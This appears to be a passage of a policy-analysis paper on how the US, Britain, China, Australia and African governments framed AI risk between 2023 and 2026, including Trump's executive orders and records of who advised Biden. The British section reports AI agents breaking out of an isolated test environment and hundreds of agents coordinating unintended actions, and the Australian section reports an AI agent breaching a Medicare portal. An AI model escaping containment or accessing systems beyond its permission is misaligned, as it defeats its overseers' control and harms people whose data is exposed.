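Trump's framework still described AI risk partly in terms of rights and harms, but it changed whom the policy was meant to protect. It added children and artists, and gave less prominence than Biden had to people who might face discrimination when they applied for a job or a home.

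### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the order views AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", meaning that AI strengthens the country but also gives attackers a new way in. Trump named adversaries who steal American technology and criminals who use AI to break into computers, but he mentioned AI developers only as talented innovators and partners.

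The final terms, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), work roughly like this:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, or secret standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
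3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory licence.

The 30-day period comes before a model goes to other trusted partners, though people often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no waiting time before the public gets the model. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

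Trump's threshold covered only cyber capabilities, while Biden's definition of a dangerous model also gave weapons development and the evasion of human control as examples. The agency in charge changed too. The Commerce Department collected developers' reports in 2023, but Trump's 2026 order had the NSA decide which models were covered. It gave Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and did not mention CAISI.

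The order's list of partners is also narrower than Biden's. It names industry, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, but not unions or civil society. This fits the prediction that outside critics have less of a role when governments use security language, though groups named in an order may still be ignored.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Trump signed Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the federal term for AI. According to the passages quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), his reason was that American innovators had advanced the technology beyond what its old name described, creating "limitless opportunities". He did not cite any risk as a reason for the change. The order called for the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

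The order did not change which technologies the law covers. The law firm Wiley explained in a note to clients, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that the new term took over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it could include a program that recommends films. The order left existing regulations and contracts as they were. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

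Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so using the same word for ordinary software makes it harder to discuss such AI in federal documents. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which in the administration's vocabulary could sound like a ban on AI in general. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

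The new term also makes presidential language harder to measure. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on a small website that tracks public statements, reported that AI.gov used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and not at all by 29 October. It also found that a White House fact sheet had retroactively applied the new name to the March 2026 framework. Other agencies were slower to adopt the term. In December Giella found both terms on a State Department page about AI supply chains, and "AI" in the names of six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement. Researchers who search for only one term will therefore see an artificial drop in attention to AI or an artificial surge of interest in superintelligence in the autumn of 2026.

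Trump's spoken remarks were more mixed than his order. In early December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and urged a little care. He had also called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

### Did the emphasis move from safety to economics and then to security?

People often say that Biden cared about safety, that Trump at first cared about growth, and that more capable models then pushed Trump towards security. Law firms have disagreed about the last stage. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* presents the June 2026 order as a shift to security. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* also describes a change, but adds that the order reinforced the administration's opposition to excessive regulation.

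The orders' statements of purpose don't fit three separate stages. The list below includes Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (George Mason University, 2025), and his December 2025 order on state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

- October 2023: America must lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society".
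- January 2025: AI dominance should promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".
- July 2025: AI will define "economic growth, national security, and global competitiveness".
- December 2025: American leadership will promote "national and economic security".
- June 2026: cybersecurity should enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

Both presidents combined economic and security goals throughout, but the emphasis changed. Order 14179 contains no security testing, while Order 14409 is largely about cyber defence. Two other changes had larger practical consequences. Discrimination and workers' rights became less prominent in 2025, and voluntary access replaced compulsory reporting by AI developers.

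Presidential documents also continued to discuss rivalry with other countries. The AI Action Plan names China repeatedly, though Orders 14179 and 14409 never mention it. The tone towards rivals changed, however. In 2023 Biden wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In June 2026 Trump wrote of protecting American ideas from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley.

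### From the wording to what officials did

The texts don't show why a president chose his words. Trump may have turned to cyber defence in June 2026 because models had become more capable, because companies or security officials pressed him to, or because he wanted to look active without regulating. Order 14409 would read much the same in each case. Its final text also doesn't show why the access period fell from 90 days to 30.

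It is just as hard to judge whether officials meant what they said. Lutnick criticised the use of national security as a pretext in the same announcement that made national security central to CAISI's work. He may have been distinguishing real threats from exaggerated ones, or he may have wanted to please companies while keeping the tests. To find out, researchers would need private records or a case in which following the stated principle would have gone against the administration's interests.

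Documents also don't always have the effects their wording implies. The firmest part of Biden's 2023 order required reports from AI developers, but the Commerce Department did not propose a detailed reporting rule until September 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office.

In Order 14179, Trump complained about social agendas and barriers to AI innovation, and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The replacement guidance of April 2025 dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. But agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, keep humans in oversight and give people a way to appeal. The order's wording had suggested a broader rollback of public protections than the guidance made, at least for the government's own use of AI.

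## Comparisons of how different countries describe AI risk

Biden and Trump both presented AI as a source of growth and a matter of national security. Researchers have checked many countries' AI strategies against the same list of themes to see how common this is. They found that nearly every government hopes to gain economically from AI, but governments differ a good deal in how much they say about security, rights and safety.

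### Coding many strategies with one scheme

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, list 20 national strategies, including those of the United States, China, Brazil, India and Australia. They took the documents from a collection kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and sorted the goals into 12 categories. Two researchers coded each document separately. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for which elements a document contained and 0.72 for how strongly it connected them. They resolved disagreements by discussion and passed the hardest cases to a third researcher.

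Economic competitiveness was a goal in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, and ethical or responsible AI in 85%. National security was a goal in only 45%, most prominently in strategies from the United States, China and countries aligned with them. The listed strategies all date from 2021 or earlier, so these figures describe official thinking before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Azin and Zandhessami also report that strategies from 2021 to 2025 balanced their goals better, but only three entries in their list include a document from 2021, so there is little evidence for that trend.

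Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, used a much larger sample. They looked for strategies from 205 states and found them in 95 countries. After leaving out documents that were unavailable or not in English, they coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They first read the documents to build a list of themes, then read them again and marked each theme as present (1) or absent (0), keeping the passage that justified each mark. They report no measure of agreement between coders, so it's hard to know how often a second reader would have made the same choices. Their counts for the 74 national strategies include:

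- support for national AI research: 71
- ethical use of AI: 68
- becoming a leader in AI: 59
- human rights as a goal: 23
- national security as a goal: 15

National security was a goal in 45% of one sample and 20% of the other. The choice of documents probably explains much of the gap. Azin and Zandhessami's sample includes more of the major powers, and they read budgets and implementation plans as well as the main strategies. Faveri and Bhasin counted only documents that were entirely about AI and covered a whole country, which excluded the Canadian defence department's AI strategy. They acknowledge that some governments may deal with AI in separate national security strategies. So neither percentage is a good estimate of how many governments see AI as a security matter.

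Faveri and Bhasin also compared countries with their regional bodies. European Union member states mentioned human rights and national security as goals more often than the European Commission did, while the Commission gave more attention to diversity and inclusion. African countries' strategies closely matched the African Union's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists may have used the continental strategy as a template.

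### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied African governments in more detail. They read strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from 2023 to 2026. They graded each government on how strongly it promoted AI as a tool for development and how much attention it gave to safety. They judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis. Like Faveri and Bhasin, they report no check of agreement between coders.

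All 14 strategies received the top grade for development. Nigeria, for example, linked AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be a hub for the continent. Safety grades varied much more. The strategies of Nigeria and Morocco got the highest grade, while those of six countries got the lowest. The table shows the safety grades of the governments for which Iluobe and Selvan graded both kinds of document.

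| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

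In four of the ten cases, leaders' public statements gave safety less attention than the national strategy did. Ethiopia is the clearest example. Its strategy got a fairly good grade, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A researcher who read only the strategy would think Ethiopia more cautious than its leaders' statements suggest.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and lost jobs, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies and the loss of human control. They found that African governments discussed proximate risks far more and largely ignored structural ones. This result depends partly on how a coder classifies the risks. Kenya's strategy, for example, warns of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, both of which another reader could reasonably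 count as concerns about concentrated power.

A shortage of money and staff could explain why many of these governments put safety second. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the answer, because disinformation and misuse of surveillance already affect African countries and can't wait. They add that large technology firms influence governments' priorities. Their study can't test that explanation because it has no evidence about contacts between firms and officials.

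### Why counting themes can mislead

Counts of themes in national strategies don't show how much weight each theme receives, a limitation AGORA's labels also had for Biden's order and memorandum. Azin and Zandhessami found that many strategies covered ethical AI, but in less detail than economic goals. Faveri and Bhasin similarly found that 68 strategies endorsed ethical use but fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation.

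Counting words more precisely doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compared strategies from the Arab Gulf states, using translation and back-translation to make English and Arabic texts comparable. It included every discussion of a term, whether in a title, a statement of fact or a recommendation. It also used a measure called TF-IDF, which, by the formula it gives, multiplies a word's frequency in one document by the total number of documents and divides the result by the number of documents that contain the word. In a set of six strategies, the frequency of a word found in only one would be multiplied by six, while the frequency of a word found in all six would stay the same. This is useful for finding what is distinctive about each strategy, but a concern that all the governments share will score low.

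Public strategies also leave out whatever governments keep secret. If a published strategy doesn't mention cyberattacks by AI, officials may be unconcerned, or they may have dealt with the matter in a classified document. Governments with large armed forces and intelligence agencies have more to keep secret, so counts of public documents may understate their security concerns the most.

Some differences between national strategies may also come from when they were written rather than from the countries. Azin and Zandhessami, for example, compare a Canadian strategy from March 2017 with a British one from September 2021. Faveri and Bhasin grouped strategies by year, but 18 of their 74 date from 2019 and only three from 2017. They decided against yearly percentages because a single document could greatly change the result for a year with few strategies.

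The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by assessing 24 countries at one date, 31 August 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutes wrote most of it, with contributors from several other countries. They used 22 indicators to score how prepared governments were for frontier AI, rather than how they described it. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical testing, checking compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so a government can describe the dangers of AI at length without having a reliable way to learn of accidents. The assessment leaves out military uses, so it too reveals little about the most secret part of policy.

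Close studies of a single government can address some of these problems because they follow one executive over time and compare its statements with its decisions.

### Britain: from safety to security and back to control

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its AI Safety Institute grew out of commitments made there. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme dangers, The Independent reported.

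On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy grow.

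Kyle described AI in terms of both security and economics. In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs and prosperity, but added that none of this would be possible unless the country reduced the risks. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave more specific reasons for the institute's new name. He wrote that it better described the institute's existing focus and matched what the public expected of such a body. He also said that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for technical ways to reduce discrimination.

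Critics thought that more than the name had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, among other specialists. He told Fortune (2025) that AI systems were already causing discriminatory outcomes, and that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and a downgrade of ethical standards.

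Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the renaming mostly made the name match the work. But Sunak had publicly included bias in the institute's purpose, so the government at least dropped a promise. To judge how much work it dropped, researchers would need to compare the institute's staff and projects on bias before and after February 2025.

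Khlaaf and Myers West take a distinction from Chauncey Starr that helps explain why the two sides disagreed. "Individual risk" is the yearly chance that one person will be killed, while "societal risk" is the chance of a single event that kills many. A body concerned with weapons and major cyberattacks mostly looks at rare disasters. An algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a loan causes a different kind of injury, and even a very large number of such refusals wouldn't look like an attack on the country.

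Kyle's answer that his department would handle bias elsewhere became harder to check in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and responsibility for misinformation went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not mention algorithmic bias. It describes a new AI Taskforce as a way to unlock growth, prosperity and better public services.

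In September 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described to Parliament how several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things that summer that their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that one agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and that, in another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. One of the incidents occurred in the AI Security Institute's own tests. Narayan began with the economic opportunities, then blamed inadequate controls and warned of a risk to "public safety and national security". He also reassured Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. His remedies were mainly about cyber defence, and included £115 million for two programmes, one on biological security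 and one on responding to incidents with AI agents.

By October Narayan was using a wider set of arguments. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and recalled the factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833 to protect child workers. He talked about jobs, AI-made intimate images and children's use of social media, and said that working people should not have to bear the cost of the change. This is much closer to a rights-and-harms frame than Kyle's announcement was, but the measures published that day were still largely about security. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to consider ways of reporting serious incidents and near misses, and to look at strengthening a cyber security bill against AI systems that escape human oversight.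 Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The announcement did not say that releasing such a system would be illegal.

Burnham's main theme on 30 November was that people must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His office also published a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

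The British case partly supports the predictions of theories of framing. After the government adopted the word "security", the institute stopped focusing on bias, as critics of security framing would expect. However, this changed a research programme and did not repeal any legal protection. The institute also did not become entirely secretive, since it published the results of the investigation into its own incident. It continued to work on the loss of human control, which Kyle's 2025 letter had already described as a risk that the government could not ignore. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

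### China: stability, security and development together

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the British argument over which of the two to use in a name would be hard to reproduce in Chinese. China's main official description of AI dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, uses *anquan* for everything from faulty software to threats against the state. A national committee on cybersecurity standards issued the framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance, unlike China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which are legally binding.

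The first version divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as biased models or poisoned training data, and those that come from its use. The second group includes cyberattacks, crime, help with building weapons, and "cognitive" risks, such as using AI to manipulate public opinion and disturb social order. The framework also covers discrimination and the risk that people could lose control of AI. The 2025 version gave more attention to loss of control and to openly released models.

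The committee told officials to encourage innovation while preventing harm, and did not present these risks as a reason to slow AI down. Security and development are therefore parts of one programme. Social stability matters to both, because unrest would threaten the state and officials see order as a condition for economic growth. This may be why Guo and Zhang found the Chinese term for safety near words for stability in official texts. The Chinese committee treated disinformation partly as a danger to public order, whereas a Western reader might class it as a harm to citizens.

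Coded evidence supports the same conclusion. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares governance documents from the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE, an association of engineers. The Chinese texts mention national strategic development 112 times, technological sovereignty 98 times, and security and controllability 86 times, compared with 62 mentions of ethical use and 36 of privacy. The published percentages add up to 107%, apparently because the total used to calculate them omits the smallest category. Recalculated from the raw counts, the three largest categories account for about 62% of all mentions. They would still lead after any reasonable correction, but the error is a reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

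None of this shows that Chinese officials care less about harm to individuals. A country's AI documents can mention privacy rarely because another law covers it, just as Canada puts some of its military AI policy in a separate strategy. Chinese officials also publish little about their internal disagreements, so outsiders can't easily tell which parts of the framework had strong support and which were compromises.

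### Australia: an economic plan meets a security incident

Australia imports most of its advanced AI models. In December 2025, its government published a National AI Plan that aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The order of these aims suggests an economic focus, and much of the plan covers investment, data centres, skills and business use of AI. The second aim includes workers and regions that might otherwise gain little. On safety, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. It did not go ahead with the compulsory safeguards for high-risk uses that it had proposed in 2024 after a consultation in 2023.

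In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An official could describe the incident as an intrusion into a government system, which calls for better cyber defences, or as a threat to patients' privacy, which calls for the company to answer to the people affected. Because OpenAI is an American company, Australian officials would have needed its cooperation to establish what the agent had done and why.

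Ministers would probably condemn any breach of health records, so angry statements after one involving AI are weak evidence that a government has changed how it sees AI. A new legal duty on foreign developers to report incidents would be much stronger evidence, particularly in a country that had recently decided against compulsory safeguards.

### Producers, allies and importers

Governments hope for economic gain from AI largely regardless of their country's position in the AI industry. This hope appears in nearly all the strategies that Azin and Zandhessami coded, and in every African strategy that Iluobe and Selvan read, although African countries produce very few advanced models. Governments in quite different positions also say that safety helps growth. Kyle argued this in Munich, and the Chinese committee made a version of the argument in its framework.

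Countries differ more in the remedies available to them. China can require companies on its territory to pass a security assessment, and the United States can negotiate early access to models with developers based there. Britain has few frontier developers, but it can examine models by agreement because it has a respected testing institute and close ties with American companies and officials. Most countries that import AI can't do this. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Iluobe and Selvan. They also cite research that found that safety tests designed elsewhere are unreliable in African conditions, partly because of the number of languages.

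Countries also tend to worry about different foreign threats. American officials fear that rivals will steal their technology or overtake them. Countries that import AI may instead worry about depending on its producers, even friendly ones, as Kenya's warning about data colonialism suggests. Chinese texts contain both concerns, since China makes advanced models but also strongly emphasizes technological sovereignty.

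A country's position in the AI industry still leaves its government plenty of choice in how it describes risk. Morocco and Egypt both import frontier AI, yet Iluobe and Selvan gave Morocco's strategy their highest grade for safety and Egypt's their lowest. Britain's position changed little between 2023 and 2026, but its ministers first listed a broad range of harms, then focused more narrowly on security, and later warned about human control. Changes of government and more capable models are more likely to explain those shifts than Britain's place in the market.

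## Records of who was invited to advise

British ministers changed how they described AI several times between 2023 and 2026, but their speeches contain little information about whom they had talked to beforehand. One prediction drawn from theories of framing is that outside critics will get a smaller share of meetings and advisory seats as officials use more security language. Researchers need records of who met whom to test this.

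### What the records contain

Governments keep four main kinds of record that can help:

- An attendance list names the people at one meeting. It rarely shows who declined an invitation, who spoke most or what anyone asked for.
- The membership list of an advisory body shows who had a regular seat, but not whether officials used the advice.
- A minister's published diary gives the dates of meetings with outsiders, the organisations they came from and usually a few words about the subject. It tends to omit text messages, chance conversations and meetings with the junior officials who write drafts.
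- A lobbying register shows who is paid to influence the government. American lobbyists report every quarter which agencies they contacted and on which issues, but they don't have to name the officials or give the dates.

American presidents can decide how much to disclose about their visitors. Donald Trump stopped publishing White House visitor logs in his first term, and Joe Biden resumed the practice. Even complete logs would omit meetings held outside the White House grounds, such as in a hotel.

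Critics have complained about closed meetings on AI since well before ChatGPT. In *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the privacy group EPIC objected that Trump's first committee on AI had met without the public, a month after a White House summit that was also closed. EPIC said the summit's report never mentioned fairness, transparency or accountability. It also filed a freedom-of-information request to find out how the committee had come about.

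Critics get little help from the law. In the 1975 case *Nader v. Baroody*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader challenged private meetings that a White House aide had convened every two weeks since June 1974 between senior officials and business organisations and other private groups. The judge noted in the *Memorandum and Order* that the White House had fully disclosed the facts, but held that the open-meeting rules for advisory committees did not apply.

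### Biden meets eight experts in San Francisco

On 20 June 2023 Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, published the guest list:

- Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer design of social media and AI
- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a researcher on bias in face recognition
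- Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory
- Sal Khan, founder of the education charity Khan Academy
- Jennifer Doudna, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley.

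California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, also attended. A White House official told reporters that some of the guests had been outspoken about AI's effects on jobs, children and prejudice, while others understood its benefits for education and medicine. The official said the White House wanted to settle on "decisive actions" within weeks and that the meeting would help it do so.

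Biden presented the meeting more as a chance to learn. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) opened by saying that he wanted to hear a range of views directly from experts and had "a lot to learn". He mentioned risks to society, the economy and national security, and compared AI with social media, which had already done harm because it lacked safeguards. He then asked the press to leave, so most of what is known about the discussion comes from guests who talked to journalists afterwards.

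Tristan Harris gave one of the fullest accounts in an NPR interview, which KALW published as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*. He had focused on "truth, trust and democracy" because he expected AI to make the disinformation already common on social media much worse. His examples were a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. He said Buolamwini's subjects included discrimination, predictive policing and the harm to people whom face recognition misidentifies.

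Steyer said he told Biden that young people could be the biggest winners or losers from AI, and that it might worsen their mental health problems. He also argued that a handful of large companies should not control the technology's future. Li wanted the government to invest in public-sector AI research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’*. Reich said afterwards that Biden was "very engaged" and asked good questions. There is much less evidence of what Etzioni, Khan and Doudna asked for.

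The guests mostly discussed problems rather than policies. When NPR asked whether anyone had suggested specific regulations, Harris said the meeting hadn't focused on them and that detailed talks were going on elsewhere in the administration. He gave legal liability as an example of a promising measure, because companies would have a reason to slow down if they had to pay for harm caused by the models they released.

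### The company meeting and the fundraisers

Biden had already met company leaders in May 2023, when he joined Vice President Kamala Harris's White House meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Boak (2023), in *Biden discusses risks, promises of artificial intelligence with tech leaders*. He later said in San Francisco that the purpose of the meeting had been to stress the companies' responsibility to make products safe before releasing them.

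Biden was also in California to raise money for his re-election campaign. He attended two fundraisers on Monday 19 June and planned two more for the day he met the experts. Boak reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, hosted one of the Monday events. The Los Angeles Times reported that Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, co-hosted one, possibly the same event. It also reported that workers and executives at Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and other technology companies had given millions of dollars to Biden's 2020 campaign.

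None of this shows that donors influenced AI policy. But a researcher who had only the list from the Fairmont would conclude that Biden spent the trip listening to people outside the industry. Campaign finance reports disclose donors' names and payments, but not what donors said to the president over dinner.

Journalists described the eight guests in different ways. The White House press office collected stories from 22 news outlets in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023). *The Washington Post* wrote of "tech company critics", CNN of a "non-industry perspective" and the Associated Press of "tech leaders". UPI said in a preview that Biden was expected to meet several big technology executives.

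These labels affect any count of meetings by type of guest. Harris, Buolamwini and Steyer clearly qualify as critics. Li had criticised the industry's dominance of AI research, but she had also led AI work at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board. Khan ran a charity, Khan Academy, which had just launched a tutoring program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Under a strict rule against commercial ties, Khan would probably not count as an outside critic, and Li would be a borderline case.

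A computer search of the written record could also give wrong results. An archivist's note under Biden's remarks names Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai because Biden had referred to the May meeting. A program that extracted every name from the page would wrongly list all four chief executives as present at the Fairmont. It could also miss Buolamwini, whose surname MeriTalk and Boak misspelled in the same way.

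### What the June meeting changed

On 21 July 2023, a month after the meeting, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, let outsiders report flaws and publish what their systems could and couldn't do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, study social risks such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October.

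The table compares these documents with what four of the guests wanted.

| Guest | Concern or request | July commitments | October order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan Harris | AI-made falsehoods; legal liability for developers, which he raised outside the meeting | Ways to mark AI-generated content | Guidance on marking and detecting such content, but no new liability |
| Joy Buolamwini | Discrimination, predictive policing and errors in face recognition | Research on bias and discrimination | Guidance for agencies on discrimination, and a report on AI in criminal justice |
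| Jim Steyer | Young people's mental health; control by a few companies | A general promise to protect children | Steps against AI-made images of child abuse, and support for competition, but no rule on mental health |
| Fei-Fei Li | Public investment | No public funding | A pilot programme to give researchers computing power and data |

The overlap is considerable, but much of it probably has other causes. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, already covered discrimination and privacy, and in February 2023 Biden ordered agencies to root out bias in their own use of AI. On the day he met the experts, MeriTalk reported that officials were already seeking commitments from companies. So the meeting can't have given them the idea, although it might have affected some of the terms.

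Li's request matches the order best and has the clearest earlier source. Li and Etzioni were both members of a task force that Congress had set up to design a national AI research resource. The task force published its plan in January 2023, five months before the San Francisco meeting. If Li and Etzioni influenced the order, they probably did so more through that long official process than through one conversation with the president.

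The requests that would have cost companies the most had the least success. The order created no liability for developers. Steyer had warned against letting a few companies steer AI, but the summer's first big result was a set of promises that seven companies had negotiated with the White House.

Others were also influencing policy at the time. The office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was preparing federal action on AI, and senior officials met two or three times a week. Security officials wanted to know more about the most powerful models. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped shape the order's reporting requirements for those models. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

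Tristan Harris was sure that Biden's team had heard him. He may be right, but a guest has good reasons to say so, and the team could have listened without changing anything. The meeting with Biden may have given civil rights and children's safety more prominence in the White House that summer. Kamala Harris then met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, but Biden had announced that meeting in his opening remarks, before the experts spoke.

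A White House meeting with executives in September 2024 had a more concrete result than the San Francisco meeting, which got its guests the president's attention. Senior officials discussed AI's need for electricity and data centres with the heads of technology and power companies, including OpenAI's. The White House then announced a new task force to coordinate data centre policy, according to Gardner and Heavey in *Tech, US officials discuss AI development, power needs at White House*. That gave the executives an official body working on their problem, though officials had presumably prepared the announcement in advance, so the meeting may not have caused it either.

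### Seats on advisory bodies

A seat on an advisory body gives critics more time to make their case than a single meeting does. Order 14110 called for a board on critical infrastructure, and the Department of Homeland Security appointed a wider group to it than the order had mentioned. The 22 members the department announced in April 2024 included Maya Wiley and Damon Hewitt, who led civil rights organisations, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights.

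They were in a minority. Thirteen members were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six came from universities, research institutes and civil society, and three held public office. Civil rights groups had seats even though the board had a security purpose, which suggests that security framing doesn't always shut critics out.

In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested what cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and civil society should each do to keep AI safe. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including those of the AI board's members, who had served for about nine months. A new administration can remove critics' access this way without changing any law or consulting anyone.

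The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has continued under many presidents, but each president chooses its members. Biden's council was mostly academic scientists, with a few industry researchers and executives from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It discussed AI with him in early 2023, and that May it started a working group on generative AI that invited submissions from the public.

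Trump re-established the council in January 2025 and named its first members in March 2026. Most were technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The council's advice on AI risk now comes partly from people who know the industry and whose companies would have to comply with any new rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, days after six AI companies signed the White House Accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are:

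- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
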